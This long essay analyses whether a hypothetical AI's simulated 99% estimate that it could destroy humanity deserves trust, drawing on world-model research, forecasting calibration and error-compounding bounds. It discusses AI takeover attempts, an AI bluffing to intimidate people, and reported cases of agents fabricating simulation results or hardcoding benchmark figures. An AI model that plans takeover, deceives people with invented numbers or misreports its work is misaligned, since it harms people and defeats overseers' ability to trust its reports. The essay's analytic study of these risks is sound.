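# Whether to Trust an AI's Simulated Estimate That It Could Destroy Humanity

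## The claim and the number behind it

Some AI systems choose what to do by first predicting the results of each option. Such a system has an internal model of how the world responds to actions. It can simulate a plan many times in that model and calculate the percentage of runs in which the plan works. Researchers have built robots and game-playing programs this way, and are now working on versions for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. If a very capable AI used this method on a plan to destroy humanity and reported that the plan would almost certainly work, how much should anyone trust that figure?

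Suppose the AI reports that its plan succeeded in 9,900 of 10,000 simulated runs. Anyone who hears this needs to know what the 99% measures, which may be a count of simulated successes or something much looser. They also need to know whether the figure is accurate, meaning close to the plan's chance of success in the real world, and whether the AI believes it, since an AI with something to gain from frightening people might bluff. Accuracy and honesty are separate questions, because an honest AI can be badly wrong and a bluffing one can be right by luck.

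### Pinning down the claim

"Destroying humanity" can mean several things. Extinction means that nobody survives. In a collapse, industry and government fail, but many people may live and perhaps rebuild. After a permanent loss of control, people might live on in some comfort but could never take decisions back from AI systems. A plan could be very likely to cause one of these outcomes and unlikely to cause another. A simulation also needs a rule that marks each run as a success or a failure, and the 99% applies only to what that rule checks. Estimates from elsewhere may concern a different outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as the security association ASIS International summarises it, discusses loss of control. It says that this may be expensive or impossible to reverse, and that experts differ widely on how likely it is.

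Ability is also separate from intention. "Would succeed if it tried" is a much narrower statement than "will happen". In September 2026 Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that AI researchers had publicly acknowledged a non-zero chance of AI killing off humanity within a decade. That is a forecast of events, and it depends on whether anyone builds such an AI and whether the AI acts, as well as on whether it would win. Call an AI's open attempt to seize control from humanity or destroy it a takeover attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Then, leaving accidents aside,

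P(AI destroys humanity) = P(takeover attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

The simulated 99% applies only to the chance that an attempt to destroy humanity would succeed. If the chance of an attempt were 1 in 200 and the 99% were accurate, the overall risk would be about half a percent.

Even the last term has no definite value until somebody specifies the conditions. An attempt that starts tomorrow, with the computers the AI has today, has different odds from one that starts in ten years. The odds also depend on how soon people notice and what they do then. The claim "I would succeed 99% of the time" is incomplete because it doesn't specify a starting date, a set of resources, an assumed human response, a deadline or an outcome.

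### From rollouts to a percentage

The internal representation is called a world model, which the survey *World Models* (2026) defines as a learned representation of an environment's dynamics that supports prediction, simulation and decision-making. A rollout is one simulated run of a plan inside a world model, from first step to outcome. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes how a system generates one. The system first encodes an observation of the real situation as a compact internal state. A policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, picks an action. The dynamics model then produces the next state, often by drawing at random from several possible ones, and the cycle repeats until the run ends.

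Because of the random draws, two rollouts of the same plan can end differently. A Monte Carlo estimate uses this: run the plan *N* times, count the *k* successes, and take *k*/*N* as the simulated success rate. Here that is 9,900/10,000, or 0.99. Another batch of 10,000 would give a slightly different count, and the standard error measures how different:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*) = √(0.99 × 0.01/10,000) ≈ 0.001.

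The standard error is a tenth of a percentage point, so a 95% interval runs from about 98.8% to 99.2%. With a million rollouts, it falls to a hundredth of a point.

This precision accounts only for sampling error, which comes from running too few rollouts, and not for model error, which comes from the world model being wrong. If the plan fails only when defenders notice it at one particular step, and the world model puts the chance of that at 1% when it is really 50%, the AI will estimate a 99% chance of success, give or take 0.2 points. The plan's chance of success in the real world is 50%, and more rollouts would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The AI could widen the interval by varying the model's assumptions from run to run, but the interval would cover only the alternatives the AI included.

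Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave this problem a general form. They were writing about reassuring calculations, such as those on whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth, and they pointed out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Write *S* for "the plan would succeed" and *A* for "the simulation is sound". Then

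P(*S*) = P(*S* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*S* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

The AI has supplied only P(*S* | *A*). If an outsider gave the simulation a 70% chance of being sound, and the plan a 10% chance of working if it isn't, the plan's overall chance of working would be 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 72%. The 70% and 10% are invented, and most of the effort in a real estimate would go into choosing defensible values for them.

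Ord and his co-authors mostly discuss tiny probabilities, which doubt about the underlying argument should raise. They note that the same doubt should lower extremely high estimates. An estimate of 99% success leaves only 1% for failure, which is little room for all the ways a simulation can go wrong. For comparison, they put the rate of dose errors in hospital drug charts at about 1 to 2%, even though the sums are simple and lives depend on them. They also observe that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. The 10,000 rollouts do not provide that independence, because they all share one world model and any flaw in it.

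### Whether a simulation took place

So far we have assumed that the AI actually ran the rollouts. But an AI could also write "I succeeded in 9,900 of 10,000 simulations" without running any, since an LLM can write any number or describe an imagined scenario in convincing detail.

Some current systems do run rollouts. Dreamer, a family of systems described in the *World Models* survey, learns its behaviour from imagined rollouts in a learned model. LLM agents, which are language models that take actions as well as answer questions, are a more mixed case. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) covers agents that use a text-based world model to predict the results of candidate actions before choosing one. Some look one step ahead, while others search a tree of possible futures, which takes much more computation. An LLM agent can also write an ordinary simulation program and run it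 10,000 times. Those runs would be real, but the program would be the world model, including whatever assumptions the LLM wrote into it.

Often, though, the "simulation" is text written by the same model that makes the decision. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested whether such text improves decisions. Three LLMs chose among four actions at 1,590 decision points in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores in which software can work out the best move exactly. Showing the models the true result of each action raised their accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, while letting them write their own predictions changed it by at most 1.2 points. The smallest model described 86% of impossible actions as having worked.

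Over whole games, however, self-written simulations raised one model's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, even though the objects they led it to look for were missing about two thirds of the time. A plain note recalling what the model had already seen produced two thirds of the same gain. Chen and Chen conclude that the simulations mostly restate what the model already believes at the moment it is useful. If that holds more widely, a narrated simulation adds little evidence beyond the AI's own opinion. But Chen and Chen tested only open models of up to 31 billion parameters, looking one step ahead in one game. Much stronger systems may do better.

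A model can learn to write forecasts in the right format without learning to predict well. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) taught a small LLM to write out an expected future with a percentage chance of success. When they used only the usual late-stage training, the model learned the format but its predictions were poorly grounded. They addressed this by first training it on many examples that included success estimates. Estimating a single step properly would have taken dozens of Monte Carlo rollouts, which was too much computation for so many examples, so they had an LLM guess the figures and relied on later training against real outcomes to correct them. Such a model's percentages can become quite good, but they are still learned judgements rather than tallies of runs.

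Access to a good simulator isn't enough to make an AI's estimate trustworthy either. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models that handle both images and text access to a simulator. In the game and robot tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment. Some models used a simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents misused roughly 15% of the predicted rollouts.

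An AI could also fabricate the number. Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PRBench*, asked coding agents to reproduce the numerical results of 30 physics papers. In several tasks the agent wrote a plausible simulation, ran into errors, and then filled the output files with fixed values or simple fitted curves, against its instructions. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a case closer to the 9,900. The agent Kimi Code wrote its benchmark results into the program in advance and generated the "per-run" figures by sampling around them. An AI could likewise print 10,000 outcomes, 99% of them successes, without running a simulation.

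It is less clear how often the strongest models invent computations. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) confirmed ten records of wholly invented computation, all from smaller, non-frontier models. It also found GPT-5.5 naming one method while using the parameters of another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) documents a session in which Claude Fable 5 mixed three made-up claims about a study's design with accurate tables, with no change in its confident tone. That was one session with one user, and newer models have since come out. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) likewise found that users could not tell from some replies whether a program had run. The code, run logs and random seeds would help, because somebody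 else could use them to repeat the count. They would show that the simulation happened, but not that its world model was right.

### Scoring a forecaster

To judge whether to trust someone's probabilities, people usually collect many of them and compare them with what happened. A forecaster is well calibrated if tasks given an 80% chance of success succeed about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. The Brier score, which reflects both, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A perfect score is 0, and saying 50% every time gives a score of 0.25.

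In this made-up example three forecasters each judge the same ten tasks, six of which succeed.

| Tasks | Result | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | succeeded | 80% | 60% | 99% |
| 5 | failed | 80% | 60% | 99% |
| 6 and 7 | succeeded | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| 8 to 10 | failed | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Average forecast | 60% succeeded | 60% | 60% | 94.5% |
| Brier score | | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.343 |

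Forecaster A is calibrated, because four of the five tasks given an 80% chance succeeded, as did two of the five given 40%. B is also calibrated but gives every task the same probability, so B's forecasts don't show which tasks are more likely to succeed. C sorts the tasks exactly as A does, and so has equal discrimination, but gets the worst score because C's probabilities are far too high. C's overconfidence, the average stated probability of success minus the actual success rate, is 34.5 points. Like C, an AI could be very good at telling which of its plans is best and still be wrong about how likely that plan is to succeed.

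A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by stating the probability it really holds. Zhang and colleagues use the score in training for this reason, penalising their model by the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome.

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast cannot show it. Even ten forecasts are far too few to establish it, and an AI could destroy humanity at most once. If the attempt succeeded, nobody would be left to record the result. If it failed after the AI had forecast a 99% chance of success, that forecast would receive a Brier penalty of 0.98. But the failure would not prove poor calibration, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 99% should be wrong once in a hundred times. A second attempt would not repeat the first, because people would have changed their defences.

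Observers can check the AI's record on other tasks and argue that it carries over to this estimate. But those tasks had known results, while this one is very different from anything tried before, and researchers have already measured overconfidence in AI systems on far more ordinary work. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, separates risk from uncertainty in estimates of AI catastrophe. Economists commonly use "risk" when the odds are known, as with a roulette wheel, and "uncertainty" when the odds themselves are in doubt. The 99% is stated as a known risk, but for the people hearing it, the odds are still in doubt.

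### The assumption that a superintelligence simulates correctly

Discussions of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, have often ignored these difficulties and assumed that such a system's simulations can be trusted. Vice's *The Superintelligent AI Says You're Just a Daydream* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom saying that we should basically assume a superintelligence could achieve whatever goals it has. That is a sensible precaution for people designing safeguards, but using it as evidence for a particular 99% estimate is circular, because it assumes the success that the simulation was supposed to demonstrate.

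Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, challenge the assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded. They note that physical law would limit even an AI with arbitrarily large amounts of intelligence and computing power. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* argues that accurate simulation requires a lot of real-world data, and that an AI can't get all of that data by thinking harder. Kaj Sotala, in a study of how capable AI might become, accepts that prediction has real limits but expects that AI could still predict substantially better than people do.

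The best reply to the sceptics came from a commenter in an online discussion of Heninger's argument, *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, who suggested that a capable AI would make plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things. This seems right, within limits. A person can plan a picnic without forecasting every gust of wind, and a plan that works across many versions of the world can succeed with a crude world model. Whether a plan to destroy humanity could tolerate as much error depends on how many of its steps require details that the model gets wrong.

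## How errors in a world model grow over a long plan

Suppose a plan has 20 necessary steps that succeed or fail independently. If each step has a 99% chance of working, the plan has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰). If each has a 97% chance, the plan has a 54% chance (0.97²⁰). So an AI that estimates 99% for each step when the true figure is 97% overestimates the plan's chance of success by about 27 percentage points.

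For a 20-step plan to have a 99% chance of success, each step has to work about 99.95% of the time, failing only about once in 2,000 tries. Confirming a failure rate that low from experience, with 95% confidence, would take roughly 6,000 tries in a row without a failure. An AI could build up a record like that for routine computing tasks, but hardly for a step that depends on how a government reacts to something new.

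In practice the steps affect each other, so the probability to multiply at each stage is the chance that the step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. A common cause can raise or lower all these probabilities together. For example, every step may get easier if defenders are slower than expected. Assuming independence simplifies the arithmetic, but the general result doesn't depend on it.

### A limit on the error

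Let *e* be the world model's error at a single step, measured as total variation distance. This is the largest gap between the probability that the model gives to any possible next event and that event's real probability. If the model puts the chance of an alarm at 2.0% when it is really 2.5%, and is no further off about anything else, *e* is 0.005. If the error is at most *e* in every situation the plan can reach, then after *H* steps

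|simulated success probability − real success probability| ≤ *H* × *e*.

The simulated figure here is what the AI would get from unlimited rollouts, so it has no sampling error. The limit comes from comparing the simulation with the real plan when both run from the same starting point. While the two are in the same state, we can pair their random draws so that they diverge at the next step with probability at most *e*. They end the same way unless they diverge at some point, and the chance of that over *H* steps is at most *H* × *e*.

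For a 20-step plan with *e* = 0.005, the two probabilities can differ by at most 10 percentage points. For a 200-step plan, the bound is 200 × 0.005 = 1, or 100 points, which is uninformative because no two probabilities can differ by more than that.

Results of this kind go back to the "simulation lemma", which Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* for programs that learn to act in an unfamiliar environment. They asked how accurate a program's model must be before its predictions about a whole course of action become reliable. In their version, the permitted error in each probability shrinks with the square of the number of steps, so a plan twice as long needs a model about four times as accurate. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, derive the simpler rule used here, in which the error grows in proportion to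 the number of steps.

Even that rule overstates the possible error for long plans, because it keeps counting new divergences after the simulation has already diverged from reality. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) corrects for this double counting. Its reasoning limits the error to 1 − (1 − *e*)^*H*, or about 63 percentage points for the 200-step plan. A simulated 99% would then be compatible with a real probability as low as 36%.

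Lobel and Parr also construct a case that reaches their limit. A process stays in a good state forever in one version of a tiny world, but in the other it has a small chance at every step of slipping permanently into a bad state. A plan would match this case if the world model left out a 0.5% chance per step that somebody discovers and stops it. Every simulated run would succeed, while the real plan would get through 200 steps only 37% of the time.

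The bound is a maximum, and most errors do less damage. A world model can be wrong about details that don't affect whether the plan succeeds, or make some steps look harder than they are. Errors can also shrink over time. *SmallWorlds* (2025) tested several learned models on simple physical scenes and found that prediction error fell in a task with a spinning object, probably because the object eventually came to rest and became easy to predict. Accuracy over short stretches is still weak evidence of accuracy over long ones, because one model started with low error that then grew exponentially, while the error of three others grew much less.

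### Where the data run out

The bound assumes that *e* holds in every situation the plan reaches. Developers usually measure a model's error on situations like those in its training data, because they have answers for those. In other situations the model has to extrapolate, and the training data has no examples that would correct its errors.

Janner and colleagues measured this effect by training a model on data gathered by one policy and testing it on policies that behaved more and more differently. The error rose with the difference, though less steeply when the model had more data. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in language models trained to simulate text games. The models were trained on games played by GPT-4o, and their simulations were often less reliable for weaker agents, which got into situations that GPT-4o rarely entered. In one science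 game, training on games from a mixture of agents made the simulated plans of the weak GPT-4o-mini carry over to the real game much better. The models did cope well with new room layouts in a household game, so a world model can handle some kinds of new situations.

Some steps in a plan to destroy humanity might resemble things people have done before, but no data exist on how billions of people, with their governments and armies, respond to an AI that is openly trying to kill them. Each successful step would also make the world less like the one that produced the training data. The model's error would therefore probably be largest late in the plan, when the AI has the least data to check its predictions against.

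Kearns and Singh's program treats a state as known only after trying every action there many times. It merges all the other states into a single dead end with no reward, so plans get no credit for what might happen there. An AI could be similarly cautious by counting a rollout as a failure as soon as it enters unfamiliar territory. For a plan without precedent, this might bring the 99% estimate close to zero. The drop would show how much of the estimate rests on extrapolation, but not that the plan would fail.

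Ignorance of this kind differs from randomness in the world because better information can remove it. This difference can change the plan's estimated chance of success even when the average chance per step stays the same. Suppose the AI doesn't know whether its opponents have a certain monitoring system. All 20 steps are sure to work if they don't, but each step works 94% of the time if they do. If the two cases are equally likely, the average step still works 97% of the time, as in the earlier example. But the plan's chance of success is either 100% or 29%, with an average of 65%. The AI could learn which case holds from one good observation, but not from more rollouts.

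### Keeping rollouts short

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, have long dealt with this problem. Practicing inside a learned model reduces the need for real-world trials, but long simulated runs drift away from reality. A program that searches for high scores may also find actions that work only because the model is wrong. Janner and colleagues kept the simulated runs short. Their program stored situations from its real experience, picked one at random, simulated a few steps from there, and learned from the result. It also kept collecting new experience and retraining the model.

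"When to Trust Your Model" reports tests of a method for learning with a world model on standard simulated robots, where real experience meant time in the full physics simulator. On a four-legged robot called Ant, the method performed as well after 300,000 steps of real experience as a leading method without a world model did after 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule began with one-step rollouts of the world model and lengthened them to 15 steps. One-step rollouts alone kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse results, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

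To show why, the researchers took a real 450-step hopping sequence and fed the same actions to the model 1,000 times. The predictions spread further apart as the sequence went on, and the regular rhythm of the hops faded. Across the test tasks, however, the model tended to predict lower rewards than the program earned, so a long rollout can be wrong without overestimating the reward.

The 2026 text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still teaches short rollouts from real states as a way to limit compounding error, and describes real experience as an essential anchor. An AI that simulates an entire plan to destroy humanity has to use the kind of long rollout this method was designed to avoid. It can start the simulation from today's real situation, but it has no real states from the middle of such an attempt to restart from.

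### How far recent world models drift

World models have improved a great deal since 2019, and researchers can now compare whole simulated attempts with real ones. Li and colleagues did this for language models. An agent first played a game inside the world model. The researchers then replayed its actions in the actual game, without letting it react to anything that went differently. They also let the agent play the actual game normally, seeing the result of each action. Their results with a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B as the world model included these:

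| Game and agent | Success in simulation | Same actions replayed for real | Playing for real with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 69% | 97% |
| TextWorld, GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SciWorld, GPT-4-turbo | 50% | 37% | 37% |
| WebShop, GPT-4o | 17% | 17% | 29% |

The first row is close to the case of the AI with the 99% figure. The plans never failed in simulation but failed almost a third of the time when carried out as written. GPT-5's plans in the same game worked every time, however, so a perfect simulated record can also be accurate. WebShop, an online shopping task, is more open-ended, and its varied search results were hard to simulate. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, GPT-4o's replayed plans did nearly as well as the model did in normal play.

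Text models also drift over time. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) reports how often simulated states passed a correctness check. The rate fell from 96.8% in the first five steps to 91.7% after step 25 for one type of model, and from 96.1% to 89.4% for the other. These declines are modest, but 25 steps is a short plan.

World models for robots usually generate video of what the robot's cameras would see. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such models with recordings of real robots. To simulate a complete task, a model has to generate 20 to 30 segments in a row, and a small mistake in one becomes part of the starting point for the next. Over 40 seconds, general-purpose video models often began plausibly and then lost track of the camera angle or turned objects into different ones. *LongForcing* (2026) notes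 that a test which stops after a few steps cannot detect failures that first appear later. An AI that had checked its world model only on ten-step stretches would have no direct evidence of how accurate the model is at step 200.

Many of these models also make tasks look too easy. Ma and colleagues found that rival entries in a public competition often overestimated robots' success, because the generated videos looked plausible even when the robot had acted badly. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports cases where earlier models showed the task completed after the robot had failed to grasp the object. One likely reason is that robot datasets mostly record successes (Tu, Wang and colleagues, *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, 2026), so models are trained on few examples of what happens when something goes wrong. An AI that learned about the world from people's records could have a similar gap,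 since people don't record every failure.

World models can also underestimate success. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) compared a video model's predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The model ranked eight robot control policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. It also ranked the effects of unfamiliar objects and backgrounds well. The episodes lasted only eight seconds, and in some of the generated videos objects appeared from nowhere.

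As with forecaster C earlier, a model can rank policies well and still get their success rates wrong. *Physical Canvas* (2026) raised the average correlation between simulated and real success from 0.60 to 0.89 by giving its model extra information about the physical state of the scene. The higher correlation helps someone choose between policies, but it doesn't show whether the best policy works 99% of the time or 80%.

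The gap between predicted and measured success rates can be quite small. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight policies whose success rates ran from 29% to 85%. Its predictions were off by 2.8 percentage points on average and never by more than 7. An older model used for comparison was off by 8.3 points on average and underestimated the best policy's success rate by 18. *DreamTrue* cut its average error from 12.9 points to 7.1. Both papers measured error against a conventional physics simulator, so these figures leave out any difference between that simulator and a real robot.

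An average error of 2.8 points is very good for comparing robots, but it is nearly three times the 1% failure rate that a 99% estimate allows. The tasks were also short and familiar. A much more capable AI would surely have a better world model than these, so today's error rates are a poor guide to how large its errors would be. The tendency for errors to build up over long plans and in unfamiliar situations is more likely to carry over to it.

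### Asking several models

Training several world models and comparing their predictions can reveal where they lack data. Janner and colleagues used an ensemble of seven neural networks, each trained on a different random resampling of the same data and each predicting a range of outcomes instead of a single one. The range represents randomness in the world, while disagreement between the networks' predictions represents a lack of data. The networks tend to make similar predictions where they have plenty of relevant data, but extrapolate in different ways where they have little. An AI could distrust any rollout on which its models' predictions disagree. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) does something similar by letting a rollout continue only while it stays where the model appears accurate.

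How the AI combines the models matters too. Janner and colleagues picked a model at random for every step, which suited their short rollouts. In the monitoring example, suppose half the models assume the monitoring system exists and half assume it doesn't. If the AI picks a model at random for every step, every rollout has a 54% chance of success, which hides the fact that the chance is either 100% or 29%, depending on whether the system exists. If the AI uses one model for each whole rollout, the two groups of models show these different success rates.

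No way of combining the models helps if they all share the same gap, and resampling a dataset cannot add an event that was never in it. If the data contain no case of rival governments working together against an AI, all seven models may assume that the governments will stay divided and predict a 99% chance of success. Their agreement would look like strong evidence, but it would result from the same missing data. Models built by different methods from different data would share fewer gaps, but they would still share some, because nobody has data from a real attempt to destroy humanity.

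### Correcting the plan along the way

The best objection to this argument is that a capable agent watches what happens, corrects its mistakes and keeps alternatives ready, so it doesn't need to forecast step 200 accurately at step 1. Li and colleagues' results support this. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini's fixed plans worked 69% of the time, but it succeeded 97% of the time when it could see the results of its actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also lists regular comparison with real observations as one of the remedies for compounding error.

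A single retry can transform the 20-step plan. If a step works 97% of the time and a second try has the same independent chance, both tries fail only 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09% of the time. The chance of completing all 20 steps rises from 54% to 98%. The gain depends heavily on what a failure does to the next try:

| What happens after a failed step | Chance per step | Chance for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
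| No retry is possible | 97% | 54% |
| One retry, with the same 97% chance | 99.9% | 98% |
| One retry, which works half the time | 98.5% | 74% |
| One retry at 97%, but one failure in three is noticed and ends the plan | 98.9% | 81% |

The third row applies when the cause of the first failure is still there. If the AI has misunderstood how something works, trying again in the same way is unlikely to help. The fourth row matters most for a plan against people. An agent in a text game can open the wrong drawer and then try another, but people who notice a failed attack can shut down computers, warn others and guard whatever the attacker needs next. If they notice every failure and can always stop the plan, retrying doesn't help and the chance of success falls back to 54%. With 20 steps at 97% each, there is a 46% chance that at least one first try fails, so the AI would often need to retry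 without being noticed.

Backups for the whole plan work in the same way. If each route has a 54% chance of success and the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 79% with two routes and about 91% with three. But the routes are not independent if they all rely on the same mistaken belief, and people who notice one fail may block the others.

When a step can't be repeated, simulating it first can help, but more simulation isn't always better. In WebShop, the game ends when the agent checks out. Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout first and go ahead only if the world model predicted success. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%, although most agents gained only a few points. With up to 50 checks, GPT-4-turbo's rate was only 26%, possibly because repeated checking changed how it behaved.

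Feedback improves the plan's chance of success more than it improves the accuracy of the 99% estimate. An agent can succeed by reacting well to surprises, but to calculate its chances beforehand it has to simulate the surprises, its own reactions and everyone else's. A person may be good at getting across a busy city without being able to say how likely they are to arrive by nine. The agents in Li and colleagues' simulations could also adjust to feedback, but that feedback came from the world model. GPT-4-turbo succeeded in 50% of simulated SciWorld games and 37% of real ones, while GPT-4o succeeded in 17% of simulated WebShop tasks and 29% of real ones.

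## How far simulation can replace experiment

Some simulations deserve a lot of trust. Governments order evacuations based on weather forecasts, and the United States relies heavily on computer models to judge whether its nuclear warheads would still work. Protein designers also have excellent models, but they still test their designs in a laboratory, where most new ones fail. Comparing these fields helps show what an AI would need before anyone could trust its 99% estimate in the same way.

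### Weather forecasts

Modern weather forecasts usually come from a batch of rollouts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its model of the atmosphere about 50 times from slightly different starting conditions. If 36 of 51 runs show rain in a town, the raw estimate is a 71% chance of rain. The AI calculates its 99% estimate in much the same way.

Unlike the AI, weather forecasters soon find out what happened. They make forecasts for thousands of places every day, so within a few months they can check how well calibrated their percentages are. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* describes continual monitoring and published accuracy statistics. Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench*, a public leaderboard, scores AI and physics-based models daily. Forecasters often find that the raw percentages are off, commonly because the runs are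 too similar to one another, and use past errors to correct them. During decades of this checking, forecasts have gained roughly one day of useful range per decade. Nobody has made any such correction to the AI's raw count of 9,900 out of 10,000.

Since 2023 the best weather forecasting models have increasingly been AI systems, which learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* (Lee, 2026), a Korean review of published results, reports that Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat ECMWF's leading physics-based model on more than 90% of 1,380 measures. Its successor GenCast, which predicts a range of outcomes, beat ECMWF's batch forecasts on 97.2% of 1,320. Both results come from the developer, but forecasting agencies have since adopted AI models of their own. In December 2025 the American agency NOAA began using one that needs 0.3%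 of the computing power of its physics-based counterpart. Physics-based models still do better in some comparisons. At more than 9,000 weather stations between July and November 2025, ECMWF's physics-based system predicted wind speed better than its AI system did, although statistical correction removed much of the gap.

Record-breaking weather is a harder test, because a model's training data contain nothing as extreme at that place. Lee reports a May 2026 study in which ECMWF's physics-based model consistently beat three AI models on record heat, cold and wind. This looked like the familiar weakness of learned models outside their training data.

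Later work suggested the opposite. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested AI models that predict a range of outcomes. These models beat ECMWF's physics-based batch forecasts on extreme heat in every region and at every forecast length examined. They missed fewer records, and their probabilities for extreme heat were better calibrated. *Beyond the record* (2026) found a similar advantage for most of the weather variables it examined, even for values beyond local historical records.

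Wessel and colleagues blame the earlier results on comparisons between single-number forecasts that aim at different quantities. Suppose a town has a 10% chance of reaching 45°C and a 90% chance of reaching 38°C, and its record is 42°C. A model trained to minimise its average squared error will predict the mean, 38.7°C, and appear to miss the danger. A model that predicts the probability of each outcome can show the 10% chance of breaking the record. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) compares single-number forecasts more fairly, and there too the AI models were usually more informative about extremes than the physics-based models.

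Learned world models can extrapolate further than many people expected, and a superintelligence's models might extrapolate further still. But researchers could resolve the dispute about record heat because record heat is common enough to supply test cases. The atmosphere also follows the same physics on a record day as on any other, and a temperature that is a record in one town may be ordinary in another. By contrast, a government facing an AI that is trying to kill everyone may behave in ways no government has before.

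### Nuclear warheads

The United States stopped full nuclear tests in 1992, after conducting more than 1,000. Its weapons laboratories have since assessed their warheads by combining computer simulation with inspections of dismantled warheads and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. Every year the laboratory directors report on whether the weapons remain safe and reliable and whether a full test is necessary, and they have repeatedly concluded that it isn't.

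This is closer to the AI's position than weather forecasting is, because the laboratories have to judge an event that they don't carry out. But they have measurements from past explosions, and they check that a simulation can reproduce them before trusting it to predict the effects of ageing. Their question is also fairly narrow, since they only ask whether a design that once worked will still work after decades in storage and the replacement of some parts. Nobody can check the answer directly without a full test, so their confidence depends on the changes being small.

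The laboratories had more trouble with a new design. In the 2000s the government wanted a replacement warhead that could enter service without a full test. In 2007 it chose the laboratory proposal more closely tied to tested designs. JASON, an independent scientific group that advises the government, reviewed the plans that year and concluded that certification was not yet assured. Congress then cut the funding. The designers had the archive, some of the world's fastest computers and decades of experience, but a moderate design change still put their simulations' results in doubt.

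### Protein design

Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into complicated shapes. Designers often want a "binder", a protein that attaches to a chosen target, because many drugs work this way. In November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose language models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code, with laboratory evidence of binding for all five targets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the counts:

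| Task | Tested | Bound the target | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing new small binders for five targets | 322 | 35 | 10.9% |
| Redesigning the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| Redesigning parts of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 | 66% |

The designs that started from a working antibody did about six times as well as the new binders. The tasks differ in other ways too, so novelty may not explain the whole gap, but we would expect this pattern if models are most reliable near cases that already work. Specialised models supplied the sequences for the new binders and selected the candidates for testing, and 89% of those candidates still failed.

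For a drug designer, 11% is a very good rate. If each design had an independent 10.9% chance of binding, testing 40 would give a 99% chance of finding at least one that does. The failures are related, because some targets are harder than others, but testing more designs still improves the odds. The model narrows an enormous search to a few hundred candidates, and the laboratory finds the ones that work. Biohub, a research organisation, describes a similar division of labour for its own specialised model, which cut the computer search for binders to days. Without the laboratory, the designer would have to pick one of the 322 designs with only about an 11% chance that it binds.

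High scores on a computer test don't remove the need for laboratory confirmation. 凤凰网 reports that 43.7% of designs by an unreleased OpenAI model met a benchmark's structural requirements, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialised protein design model. But the benchmark checks designs by computer, and the results had not yet been confirmed in the laboratory. An AI that scores its plans in a simulation also has only computed results, which experiments have yet to confirm.

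In all three fields, trust comes from comparing predictions with real outcomes in similar cases, and it weakens as the new case differs more from those cases. An AI could build such a record for the routine steps of its plan, but not for the whole plan.

### Could a superintelligence skip trial and error?

Some people think a sufficiently intelligent AI wouldn't need such a record. In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, published a widely read list of his reasons for expecting superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless people stop building it. In one example, an AI invents a radically new technology and uses it against humanity. Nikita Sokolsky replied that the example assumes the AI can go from design to working product without the trial and error that human inventors need.

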